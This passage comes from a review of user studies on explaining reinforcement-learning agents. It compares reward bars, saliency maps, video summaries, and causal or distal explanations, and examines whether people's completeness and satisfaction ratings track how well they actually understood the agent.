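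The sentence about the next action worked best for the agent that tried to survive, whose goal participants identified 46.5% of the time. But participants chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, when an even spread would have been 100, and only about a third of those 144 were correct. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to stay alive. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

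The researchers learned little from how long people took to answer. Correct answers took longer than incorrect ones only for the sentence about the next action, perhaps because people had to imagine what the action might lead to.

Participants were also too confident. According to the paper's figures, they felt confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, but about 38% of those were correct. With the video, accuracy mostly rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the sentence about the next action, "very confident" answers were correct only 21% of the time.

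Towers and colleagues conclude that ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with accuracy. The average scores partly support this. Participants rated the video and the sentence almost equally for understanding, but accuracy was 24 points higher with the video. The reward chart came second in accuracy but last in both ratings.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that individual ratings didn't track accuracy. Towers and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, and elsewhere in the paper they call the relationship weak. Each participant answered only four questions per explanation, so one lucky guess raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points. Where accuracy was close to 25%, most correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which no rating could predict. The video is the fairest test of the claim, and participants' confidence did help predict their accuracy there.

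The study also had no group without explanations, although the sentence about the next action comes close to the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers recommend. The two most accurate methods came from Towers's earlier work, so an independent replication would be useful. The test can't show whether an explanation is complete, because participants didn't rate completeness and each agent had only one or two sources of reward, so nobody had to weigh several reasons.

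### Do better ratings go with better answers?

Hase and Bansal looked for the same relationship in an experiment where participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. Both ranges include zero but are also consistent with a useful relationship, and Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled one out. Their 32 participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, so lay users might have answered differently.

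When they combined four explanation methods into one, participants rated the combination among the best, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. The estimated gains were 3.8 points for reviews and 0.3 for income records. People may therefore value additional information without being able to use it.

Shymanski compared useful explanations with empty ones in a study of when to claim a US Social Security pension. A useful explanation might be that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments, while an empty one might be only that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits. The 189 participants practised with useful explanations, empty ones or none, and then took a test without help. Their answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied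 with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

Two of the three statements behind that rating were about enjoying the AI, which may explain why empty explanations scored just as well. Other ratings correlated with performance. People who felt that the explanations had helped them tended to make smaller errors (r = −0.32), as did people who were satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39). But they gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their error on every answer, so they may have been rating their own success as much as the explanations.

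Boggess and colleagues found that Hasse diagrams helped people answer questions about how robots coordinated. People's completeness ratings also rose slightly, but none of their other ratings did. This hints that completeness ratings may follow understanding more closely than other ratings do, but with several ratings to compare, the rise could be due to chance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives some support to the idea that questionnaires can track performance. It introduces a questionnaire whose scores correlated with measures of how well people and agents worked together.

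### Satisfaction as a goal in itself

When satisfaction ratings and accuracy differ, researchers can't use one as a substitute for the other. Satisfaction still matters, because a hospital may reasonably want nurses to feel that the robot answers their questions, and a nurse who finds the explanations irritating will stop reading them, however informative they are. Ratings are the right evidence for a claim that nurses like the explanations, but not for a claim that nurses understand the robot or have heard all its reasons.

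Misplaced satisfaction can also do harm. A nurse who wrongly expects the robot to use the corridor during rest hour may ask or check if she feels unsure, but probably won't if she is fully satisfied with the explanation. An empty explanation doesn't always make things worse, though. In Shymanski's study, people who received one did about as well on the test as people who received none.

A low score is sometimes the fault of the test. A nurse may be satisfied with an explanation because it answered their question, such as why a parcel was late, but then fail a test about noise, which has no bearing on their work. Researchers should therefore base test questions on decisions that users make.

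A wrong answer does not prove that the explanation was incomplete, either. If the nurse gets the rest-hour question wrong, the explanation may have left out noise, or the nurse may have read about it and forgotten. To tell which, the researcher has to check the explanation against the list of reasons.

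## Studies that gave users more of the reasons

Several research groups have given some users a fuller explanation of an agent than others and compared how well each group understood the agent. Users who got the fuller explanation often understood the agent better, but they didn't always rate the explanation more highly. In most of these studies, the fuller explanation also differed in other ways, such as its layout or accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much the additional reasons helped.

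### Reward bars, saliency maps or both

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues gave 124 students different amounts of information about the same agent. A longer account by Anderson and colleagues (2020) also covers mental load. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. But about half of the participants were studying engineering, and 78% had spent at least ten hours playing similar games, so they were probably better prepared than most end users.

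The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, it stood in the middle of a map with four quadrants and had to attack an object in one of them. It gained points when enemies took damage and lost points when it or its allies did. There were four groups of about 31 people:

| Group | What participants saw after each decision |
| --- | --- |
| Control | The agent's action and its effect on the game |
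| Saliency | The same, plus maps of the objects that influenced the agent |
| Rewards | The same as the control group, plus bars for six types of expected reward for each of the four possible actions |
| Both | All of the above |

Participants predicted which object the agent would attack before they saw its action and the explanation, so the explanation couldn't reveal the answer. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions.

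The researchers scored these descriptions out of 100. They gave 25 points each for saying that the agent acts consistently, that it tries to maximise its score, and that it attacks enemies rather than allies. They gave 12.5 points each for saying that it prefers large targets and that it prefers healthy ones. Participants could also earn small bonuses for subtler insights and lose a few points for misconceptions. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the descriptions with 90.2% agreement, and one researcher then coded the rest.

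Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a difference of about 23 points. This doesn't prove that people need both explanations. Anderson and colleagues report no test of whether both together were better than reward bars alone. The groups were also so small, and their scores so spread out, that a single explanation would have had to raise the average by about 16 points to beat the control group significantly. Participants who saw reward bars, whether or not they also saw saliency maps, scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

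The scores are also a poor measure of whether participants knew all the agent's reasons, because someone could get full marks without mentioning any of the six reward types. What participants wrote is more informative. For example, only eight showed that they understood a flaw in the agent that was visible in the reward bars. All eight had seen the bars, as had more than 50 others who didn't show this understanding. During training, the agent sometimes attacked allies at random to explore, and it learned to expect penalties for this. After training, it appeared never to attack an ally unless it had no other choice, but its Q-values still included the penalties. The bars therefore often showed large predicted losses from damage to allies even when the agent was attacking an enemy.

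Reward bars also seemed to help people predict one of the agent's unusual habits. The agent ignored enemy tanks, even those threatening an ally, unless there were no other enemies on the map. None of the six reward types was for destroying tanks. At all three decision points with an enemy tank, the two groups with reward bars predicted the agent's choice more accurately than the two groups without them. So people can also use a complete list of reasons to work out what doesn't affect an agent's choices, provided they know the list is complete. A nurse with such a list for the delivery robot could work out that a weak radio signal on the landing makes no difference.

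Elsewhere, the explanations did not reliably improve predictions. Each of the four groups, including the control group, was the most accurate at several decision points, and no group showed evidence of improving over time. At one decision point, everyone in the rewards group was wrong. Some people with both explanations were right because they also considered how much the agent focused on its own health, which the saliency maps showed, but their group as a whole did no better than guessing among the four quadrants.

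### When the full set is too much

At three decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group the most accurate. At one of these, a control participant correctly predicted the agent's target by picking the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to consider the agent's own health, which objects were friends or enemies, and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. Another wrote that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor for movement".

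Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index. Those who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported significantly more mental demand than those who had seen only saliency maps (p = 0.007). To check whether the two explanations together caused more time pressure than the sum of their parts, the researchers calculated an expected rating:

expected rating with both = saliency group + rewards group − control group

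Subtracting the control group's average avoids counting the pressure of the game itself twice. The actual rating was significantly higher than expected (p = 0.015). The group with both explanations also took longer than the equivalent estimate at every decision point. Its members ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

But the group given both explanations also had more to read than the two single-explanation groups combined. The saliency group saw one row of maps, whereas people with both explanations could look at four. They may have spent their extra time on the additional maps rather than on combining the two kinds of explanation. The study is good evidence that this amount of material was too much for some people in the time allowed, which was eight minutes for most decisions. It doesn't show how much material is too much, or whether five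 reward differences about one corridor would come close to that amount.

Anderson and colleagues report no ratings of satisfaction or completeness, so their study also does not show whether people who received both explanations felt they had all the reasons.

### Showing more of the agent's behaviour

Explanations of single decisions can leave users unsure how the agent behaves elsewhere, so some researchers have combined these local explanations with HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments for a summary of the agent's behaviour. It treats a moment as important if the Q-values of the available actions are far apart, because a wrong choice would then greatly reduce the agent's expected reward.

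Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested video summaries combined with saliency maps on 133 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants watched summaries of three agents trained to play Pacman with different rewards. Each summary had five short clips. Two groups saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and two saw clips of randomly sampled moments. In each pair, one group also saw a saliency map laid over the video.

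Participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in writing. They also saw pairs of agents and chose which agent they would want to have play for them. After each of these two tasks, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations.

People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips were significantly better at choosing the important objects and were also more satisfied. Every summary had five clips of the same length, so the difference came from which moments the clips showed.

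The saliency maps, which did add information, made no significant difference to understanding or satisfaction. People who saw both HIGHLIGHTS clips and saliency maps tended to write better descriptions, but the difference wasn't significant. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers, and one wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant". Another didn't know whether it was better for an agent to look around the whole board or focus on a small area. Huber and colleagues also suspect that the maps were hard to follow in a moving video.

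Septon and colleagues took the study where people had to work out agents' priorities and replaced its saliency maps with reward bars. After excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they had 127 participants in an experiment with a driving game and 159 in one with Pacman. Participants again saw either important or randomly sampled moments, with or without the reward bars. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, they said which one the agent prioritized or whether it favored neither.

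The reward bars improved accuracy in both experiments, whichever way the researchers chose the moments (p < 0.02 in the driving game and p < 0.001 in Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pacman. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars was no better overall than using reward bars with randomly sampled moments. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS moments with reward bars identified this preference 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw random moments with reward bars. But the margins of error overlap, so this difference could easily be chance.

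The improvement from the reward bars probably overstates how useful they are in general. The bars showed how much of each reward the agent expected, and participants had to say which reward it preferred. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited this task too well. Because the bars apply to one moment at a time, participants who received them also saw still images instead of the videos the others watched. They therefore learned more about the agent's expected rewards but saw less of what it did.

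The groups with better accuracy did not report clearly higher satisfaction. In the driving game, satisfaction was about the same in all four groups. In Pacman, it averaged 4.93 out of 7 in the group that saw only random clips and between 5.34 and 5.39 in the other three. Septon and colleagues conclude that reward bars did not increase satisfaction compared with the video summaries. They adapted five statements from Hoffman and colleagues' work, but none was about whether the explanation was complete. The closest was about whether it contained enough detail to recognise the agent's strategy.

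The reward bars in this study also had faults that participants had little chance of noticing. In the driving game, the bars left out the penalty for crashing, as in Amitai and colleagues' study. In both games, the researchers trained the agents with HRA, the older method of reward decomposition, so the bars may have shown poor predictions of future rewards. Participants could still score well, because they only had to say how the agents ranked the rewards shown in the bars.

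*xSRL* (2024) describes a similar comparison with 270 students and online participants, who answered questions about agents that were either safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Explanation | Safe agents | Unsafe agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Global | 73.7% | 60.4% |
| Both | 77.4% | 60.4% |

Adding local explanations to global ones was associated with a gain of 3.7 percentage points for safe agents but no gain for unsafe agents, which are more dangerous to misunderstand.

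### Explaining every failure in a plan

In 2023, Boggess and colleagues came closer to varying the number of reasons while keeping the kind of explanation the same. They compared their method, which explained every failure in a user's plan, with a baseline that explained only the first. Eighty-eight people recruited through university mailing lists used both methods, in random order. Both methods appeared in the same interface, so layout can't account for the results.

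Participants saw a plan that the robots could carry out, a plan they couldn't, and an explanation of why they couldn't. They then judged whether a third plan would work, and could answer "not sure". In the search-and-rescue example, the impossible plan starts with the obstacle and later has robot I rescue the victim without robot III. The third plan correctly starts with the fire but again sends robot I to the victim alone. The full explanation covers both problems, so a careful reader can tell that the third plan will fail. The baseline mentions only the fire, so someone who relies on it could reasonably conclude that the third plan will work.

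Participants answered an average of 3.1 out of four questions correctly with the full explanations and only 0.6 with the baseline. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would give an average of 2. Some people may have chosen "not sure", but the low score also suggests that the baseline misled participants, like the nurse who puts a gate across the top step and expects the robot to take the short way.

The ratings differed much less. Participants rated the full explanations higher on average on all seven statements, but the difference in completeness was not significant. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have misjudged completeness because they didn't know how many failures each plan contained. The baseline referred to the "first" failed task, a small hint that there might be more, but readers couldn't tell from it whether there was a second.

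The safer conclusion is that a large gain in correct answers came with small changes in all the ratings, not that completeness ratings are less sensitive than the others. The researchers report significant differences for understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability, but their statistics are not quite consistent. Understanding and detail have the same test value, Z = −1.6, but p-values of at most 0.05 and 0.01 respectively. A Z of −1.6 normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, or 0.055 if the test is one-sided. Z for completeness was −1.2, which isn't far from −1.6.

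The additional failures can't explain the whole gain either. Two of the four plans in each set had only one failure, so both methods explained every failure in those plans. People still did better on those two with the full explanations. They must have averaged at least 1.1 correct answers on them, even if everyone got the other two right. With the baseline, they averaged at most 0.6 on the same two, because they averaged only 0.6 correct answers across all four questions.

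The baseline must therefore have had another weakness. Boggess and colleagues say that it couldn't always identify when robots had to cooperate. For example, it could miss that a robot needed help to rescue the victim, even when this was the plan's only failure. The full explanations may have helped because they covered more failures, because they explained each one better, or both. Separate scores for plans with one failure and plans with several would show how much each reason contributed, but the paper reports only the total.

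### Adding what the robots may need

Boggess and colleagues (2026) tested summaries and explanations for robots that act independently, each with its own policy. They again recruited people through university mailing lists, and each participant used both the new method and a baseline, in varied order. Participants had to be adults fluent in English, but the researchers don't mention excluding people with training in AI.

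Twenty people took part in the test of summaries. The baseline had a separate flowchart for each robot, showing the sequences of tasks it had completed over 100 runs. People had to compare the flowcharts to see which robots worked together. The new summaries came from Hasse diagrams but appeared as a table of which robots did each task, with a list of rules about the order of tasks. Participants saw the three most frequent plans and the likelihood of each. They answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with these summaries, compared with 3.1 with the baseline (p ≤ 0.01).

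Completeness was the only rating that rose significantly (p ≤ 0.04), and the increase would not be significant after a strict correction for testing seven ratings. Even if the increase is real, it doesn't show that people noticed a larger amount of content, because the baseline included every observed sequence for each robot, while the new summaries were limited to three plans. The new summaries added information about how the robots' tasks fitted together, which many of the questions were about.

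As in Shymanski's study, participants knew their scores before they rated the explanations, so the higher completeness ratings may partly reflect those scores. A nurse who reads about the robot's detour gets no such feedback, so the study can't show whether a nurse would notice the same gap.

In the test of explanations, 21 participants answered questions about when robots perform a task, why they don't perform it under certain conditions, and what they do next. The baseline explained each robot separately and then merged the results. It could leave out conditions that depended on other robots and include irrelevant ones. The new explanations separated what must happen from what "may" need to happen.

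For instance, two robots might always complete task A before task C, while the records leave it unclear whether they also need to complete task B first. The new explanation would list A as required and B as possibly required. The baseline could not express this uncertainty.

Accuracy rose significantly for all three types of question, and so did all seven ratings. Completeness showed the strongest result (Z = −3.21), and the published test value implies that nobody rated the baseline as more complete than the new explanations. Judging by the Z values, five of the seven rating improvements, including completeness, would remain significant under the strict correction. This is the best evidence in these studies that people can recognise a better explanation as more complete, though it comes from only 21 people.

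This result is weaker evidence that participants were responding to additional reasons, because the new "when" explanations were shorter than the baseline's in separate computer tests. For nine robots and seven tasks, the baseline listed 54 conditions and the new method listed 11, two of them uncertain. The study used a smaller example with four robots and four tasks, but if the same pattern held there, participants gave higher completeness ratings to explanations with fewer conditions. They may have valued the information about other robots, the absence of irrelevant conditions, or being told that some conditions were uncertain.

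Each participant also saw both methods, and comparing them may have made omissions easier to notice. Participants in the 2023 study could also compare the methods, but their completeness ratings didn't differ significantly between the two. The paper on that study doesn't mention telling participants their scores.

### What each study varied

The table compares the main studies by what the fuller or better version added and what else was different:

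| Study | What it added | What else differed | Completeness rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderson and colleagues | A second kind of explanation | Four rows of saliency maps instead of one | None reported |
| Huber and colleagues | Saliency maps over the same clips | Little, but the maps made the videos harder to follow | Only average satisfaction reported |
| Septon and colleagues | Reward bars | Still images instead of videos | No question about it |
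| Boggess and colleagues, 2023 | Every failure instead of the first | Better information about cooperation | Higher, but not significantly |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2026, summaries | Cooperation and task order | Layout and amount of detail about each robot | Significantly higher before correction |
| Boggess and colleagues, 2026, explanations | Uncertain conditions and links between robots | Fewer irrelevant conditions | Significantly higher |

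None of these studies tests content completeness alone. Huber and colleagues best isolated the effect of added information, since people with saliency maps saw the same kinds of clips as people without them. But a saliency map shows where the agent looks rather than naming another reason, so their result is better evidence about saliency maps than about completeness.

The 2023 study by Boggess and colleagues is closer in content, because explaining a second failure adds a reason. A better baseline would have been their explanation with everything after the first failure removed. Both versions would then have described cooperation equally well, and any difference on plans with several failures would have come from the missing reasons.

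## Studies that changed the kind of reason

The nurse can act on the explanation "The robot could fall on the stairs", but can hardly act on a Q-value. If the nurse also rates the explanation about the stairs as more complete, the rating may depend more on whether the nurse can use the reasons given than on how many there are.

Several research groups have compared explanations that give different kinds of reason. The kind of reason strongly affected how useful people found an explanation, and often how well they predicted the agent's behaviour. Its effect on completeness ratings is less certain, partly because the more usable explanation usually also contained more information.

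### The same number in different units

*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations that gave a Q-value with explanations that gave a probability of success. The researchers showed 228 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk eight moves by robots, such as going into the next room on the way to a table. After each move, participants saw one of the two kinds of explanation, chosen at random. For one move, the explanation was either that going right had a Q-value of 0.621 or that it had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. Participants rated the usefulness of each explanation from 0 to 10. The researchers excluded people who finished in under five minutes, which left 183.

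| Participants | Q-value | Probability of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84 non-experts | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 experts | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The non-experts rated their expertise in machine learning from 0 to 2 out of 10, and the experts rated theirs at 8 or more.

One of the researchers' methods calculates the probability directly from the Q-value:

P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the result is set to 0 if it falls below 0 and to 1 if it rises above 1. With Q = 0.621 and R = 1, the formula gives 0.897, which matches the 89.7% in the explanation. So the two versions of that explanation seem to contain the same information in different units, which makes this study better evidence than most that the kind of reason matters by itself.

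Cruz and colleagues tested whether each average rating differed from 5, the midpoint of the scale, but did not test whether the two kinds of explanation differed from each other. This hardly matters, because the gap among non-experts was more than five points. A bigger limitation is that participants rated usefulness, not completeness. They also only watched the robots and never had to use the explanations, as the researchers acknowledge.

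The more popular unit can also be misleading. Suppose a robot always reaches its goal in exactly 23 steps, receives a reward of 1 there, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its Q-value at the start is 0.9²², or about 0.1, and the formula turns this into a 50% probability of success. A non-expert would conclude that the robot fails half the time, although it never fails, and nobody could notice the error from the explanation alone.

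Neither the Q-value nor "The corridor has a 95% chance of success" includes any item from the nurse's list (stairs, delays or noise), so they are equal in content completeness. The nurse might still find the success probability far more useful.

### Contrasts that help and contrasts that send the reader elsewhere

Four of the eight explanations in the same study answered the question "why" and gave one number. The other four answered "why not" and gave numbers for both the robot's move and the alternative. Non-experts preferred the contrast, while experts slightly preferred the single number:

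| Explanation | Non-experts, one move | Non-experts, two moves | Experts, one move | Experts, two moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value | 1.38 | 2.50 | 7.41 | 7.26 |
| Probability | 7.25 | 7.88 | 8.58 | 8.15 |

Adding a second number to an explanation raised non-experts' ratings by 1.12 points for Q-values and 0.63 for probabilities. Switching from Q-values to probabilities raised them by more than five points. Non-experts rated a contrast between two Q-values far lower than a single probability, so in this study the kind of number mattered much more than the addition of a second one.

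The gain from the contrast is also less certain, because the "why" and "why not" explanations concerned different moves, and some moves may have been easier to explain. Among all participants, the contrast for a robot arm sorting coloured objects (a 60.8% chance of success against 38.4%) had the weakest result of any probability explanation when compared with the midpoint. The contrast for a small walking robot (95.8% against 89.7%) had one of the strongest.

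Contrast did worse in the study by Narayanan and colleagues, which tested explanations of whole policies. It compared contrastive explanations, which refer the user to a familiar policy, with complete ones, which don't. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same size or smaller, and no worse when they were larger.

The likely reason is that readers have to look up the other policy. A nurse might read that the new robot behaves like the old one except near staircases. This explanation is short, but a nurse who has forgotten what the old robot did must check before predicting what the new one will do. The robots in the study by Cruz and colleagues gave both numbers in one sentence, so there was nothing to look up. The two results are compatible and suggest that a contrast helps non-experts when the explanation contains both sides.

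Users may also prefer a wider scope. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a pilot study by van der Waa and colleagues, who translated an agent's decision problem into terms people could understand and generated answers to contrastive questions. Participants preferred explanations of the policy to explanations of a single action. However, policy explanations cover more, and the preference doesn't show which kind people understood better.

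### Reasons that lead to a goal

Madumal and colleagues asked about completeness. They recruited 120 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and split them into four equal groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Three groups could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions about the agent's actions as they liked, and received answers as text with a diagram. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. They scored two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", up to a maximum of 16.

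| Group | What the explanation contained | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | What the action changes, and the goal it serves | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | The same kind of chain, with the agent's smallest individual actions added | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | A variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| No explanation | Only the clips | 8.53 |

The causal group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable group (p = 0.034). The paper's text swaps these two p-values, but its table of comparisons gives them correctly. The relevant-variable group scored barely higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.930).

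"I don't know" earned half as many points as a correct answer, so a participant could have scored 8 by choosing it every time. The averages barely changed when the researchers gave it zero points, which implies that only about six of the 960 answers were "I don't know". The causal group therefore got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with about 4.2 in the group without explanations.

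Participants could explain the behaviour in half of the new clips with a causal chain they had already seen. For the other half, they had to combine parts of different chains. They did only slightly worse on those clips, so they were probably not just repeating remembered answers.

The table shows how much higher the causal group's ratings were on the five-point scale:

| Statement | Than relevant variable | Than no explanation |
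| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.87 (p = 0.012) | 0.71 (p = 0.061) |
| Sufficient detail | 1.01 (p = 0.002) | 0.75 (p = 0.039) |
| Satisfying | 0.74 (p = 0.029) | 0.63 (p = 0.082) |
| Helps me understand | 0.40 (p = 0.316) | 0.33 (p = 0.497) |

The difference in completeness ratings between the two kinds of explanation is still just significant after a strict correction for four ratings, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The comparison with no explanation is harder to interpret because that group had no explanation to rate. It gave slightly higher completeness ratings than the relevant-variable group. If that wasn't chance, a sentence about one variable may have made people wonder about the others.

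Oddly, the ratings for understanding changed least. People given causal explanations predicted the agent better and found the explanations more complete, but didn't clearly feel that they understood more. If completeness ratings simply followed a feeling of understanding, both ratings should have risen.

The causal explanations both contained more and led to a goal, and either difference could have made them more complete. The answer about the supply depot names the depots and then the goal, while a relevant-variable explanation stops after something like the first part. Adding the goal gives another reason, and it is the kind people look for when they explain each other's actions.

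Two other results suggest that the amount of explanation was not decisive. The detailed group saw a larger causal graph but predicted no better than the causal group, and not significantly better than either of the other two groups. Within the causal group, participants who asked more questions didn't score significantly higher than those who asked fewer (p = 0.33), although those who asked more may have done so because they were confused.

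Neither result is strong. Within the margin of error, the difference between the two causal groups ranges from 1.1 points in favour of the detailed version to 2.6 points against it. Comparing their completeness ratings would be most useful here, but Madumal and colleagues give figures only for the shorter version. They found no significant effect of any explanation on trust.

### Saying what the action makes possible

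Madumal's group then looked at how people explain an agent in their own words. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 30 participants watched agents play StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations. They most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the situation, such as the number of buildings. What the agent would do later came third. One person wrote that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers and then attack.

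In what psychologists call an opportunity chain, one event enables a second, which causes a third. A delivery robot might charge its battery at eleven so that it can make a long trip at noon. An explanation that mentions only the battery level would leave out the trip, which is the reason for charging.

The researchers therefore added the later action, which they called the distal action, to their explanations. When the agent trains a soldier, the causal explanation is that this gives it more army units, which serve its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer than 18 units, the best number, and that training a soldier enables it to attack. The researchers also took the reasons from a simplified copy of the agent's policy, because their earlier method showed why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent had chosen it.

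Ninety people each did three tasks, with a different kind of explanation for each. In the first two, they watched an agent fight an opponent and then rescue a lost unit, and predicted its next action. In the third, they controlled part of the map and had to help the agent construct a series of buildings, so they were asked what they themselves would do next. For each task, 30 people received each kind of explanation, and everyone answered four questions.

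| Task | Correct, no explanation | Correct, causal | Correct, distal | Top rating for completeness, causal | Top rating for completeness, distal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fight | 38% | 50% | 60% | 45% | 56% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | 35% | 33% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% | 20% | 40% |

The 50% figure for causal explanations in the fight comes from the comparison with distal explanations. The comparison with no explanation gives 53% for the same group, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

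Distal explanations were significantly better than causal ones only when people worked with the agent. In that setting, they led to many more correct answers and twice as many completeness ratings of 5 (both p < 0.001). In the rescue task, the same kind of addition made no difference to completeness ratings.

The researchers say they don't know why the joint task was different. People may judge completeness by what they have to do. Someone who watches a rescue can follow it without knowing what each move enables, but a partner who doesn't know the agent's next step may get in its way. If so, a nurse who has to open a door for the delivery robot would notice that an explanation left out where it was going next, while a visitor in the corridor would not. Another possible reason is leakage, since explaining what the agent's move makes possible may come close to telling a partner what to do.

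The result for completeness is also weaker than its p-value makes it look. The test statistic is consistent with treating the 120 ratings for each kind of explanation as independent, but they came from only 30 people, who gave four ratings each. If each person had given the same answer all four times, there would in effect be only 30 ratings, and the p-value would rise to about 0.09. The correct p-value lies between that and the reported one. The difference in correct answers is more reliable, because it was also significant in a comparison of people's total scores.

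The new study only partly supported the earlier one. Causal explanations led to significantly more correct answers than no explanation in just one of the three tasks, the fight (p = 0.019). Even in that task, the difference in people's total scores was not significant (p = 0.056).

### Naming the danger

The explanations developed by Alabdulkarim and colleagues name the things in the surroundings that attract or threaten the agent. To find them, the researchers train an additional model for each source of reward, which they call an influence predictor. It learns alongside the agent from the same experiences, but receives only the rewards from its own source:

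U_c(s, a) ← |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

This resembles the Q-learning rule, with c for the source of reward. The bars around r_c take its absolute value, so a penalty counts as a strong influence rather than a low value. The delivery robot would have one predictor for falls and another for collisions. When the nurse asks why the robot didn't take the short route, a program simulates both routes, compares each influence along them, and inserts the ones that differ into a sentence.

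Because of the "max" in the formula, each predictor gives the values that would hold if all later moves headed for its own source, as in HRA, an older method of reward decomposition. The predictor for falls would therefore describe a robot that steers towards the stairs. Its values indicate how close a danger is, which is not quite the same as how likely the robot is to run into it.

The researchers checked the predictors by combining them to guess the agent's actions in a simple grid. The guesses were right 72% of the time overall, and more than 90% where the influences were strong. An explanation that names a nearby danger is therefore probably correct, but an explanation given far from any reward is less likely to be correct.

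In the first user study, 81 people watched an agent that had to reach a green square by going up or down past coloured shapes. Some shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. Participants first predicted which way the agent would go, and the researchers made the shapes on that side dangerous so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. Participants then saw either an explanation or only the correct answer, and made two more predictions.

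| What participants saw | Both predictions correct |
| --- | --- |
| A sentence naming the dangerous shapes | 85.7% (18 of 21) |
| The average Q-value of each route | 66.7% (14 of 21) |
| A map coloured by the agent's values | 63.2% (12 of 19) |
| Only the correct answer | 55.0% (11 of 20) |

Guessing would have given 25%. The sentences were significantly better than the correct answer alone, but the other comparisons were not significant. The statistic reported for the significant comparison (χ² = 4.404 with three degrees of freedom) would not be significant as printed. It would be significant with one degree of freedom, which is the right number for comparing two groups.

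The sentences averaged 3.62 out of 5 for completeness, significantly higher than the coloured map's 2.42. The test is reported as F(3, 81), but with 81 people in four groups, the second number should be 77. The result is still significant after this correction.

The map had a value for every square, so it contained far more numbers than the sentence, but it didn't show what those values came from. One participant tried to read it but "found it confusing and unclear". In their written reasoning, 71% of people who read the sentences used the kind of information the sentences gave them. Only 21% of those who saw the map and 28% of those who saw the Q-values used the kind of information they were given. Many in these two groups relied instead on how the agent had behaved before. This is good evidence that people use some kinds of reason more than others, and it doesn't depend on their opinion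 of the explanation.

The completeness ratings are weaker evidence. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report no significant difference in completeness between the sentences and the Q-values, even though the Q-values gave no reason. With about 20 people per group and ratings this varied, only a difference of about 1.1 points or more would have been significant, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. Still, this result can't support the abstract's general claim that people found the new explanations more complete.

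About a fifth of the comments on the sentences also asked for more information. One person wanted a reason behind the reason given, asking what made the purple circles safer than the blue squares. The total behind the one-fifth figure is unclear. The exact percentages fit totals of at least 19, 17 and 15 comments on the three explanations, or 51 in all, but the researchers could categorise only 42% of responses, which would be 34. They may have counted several comments from the same person.

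### Better predictions without better ratings

The second study by Alabdulkarim and colleagues used Crafter, a simple version of the game Minecraft, in which an agent named Jade collects materials and makes tools to dig up a diamond. The study used 15 influence predictors, for things such as collecting wood, building a table and staying healthy. To stop people from relying on what they knew about Minecraft, the researchers changed the pictures so that trees looked like rocks and zombies looked like ducks.

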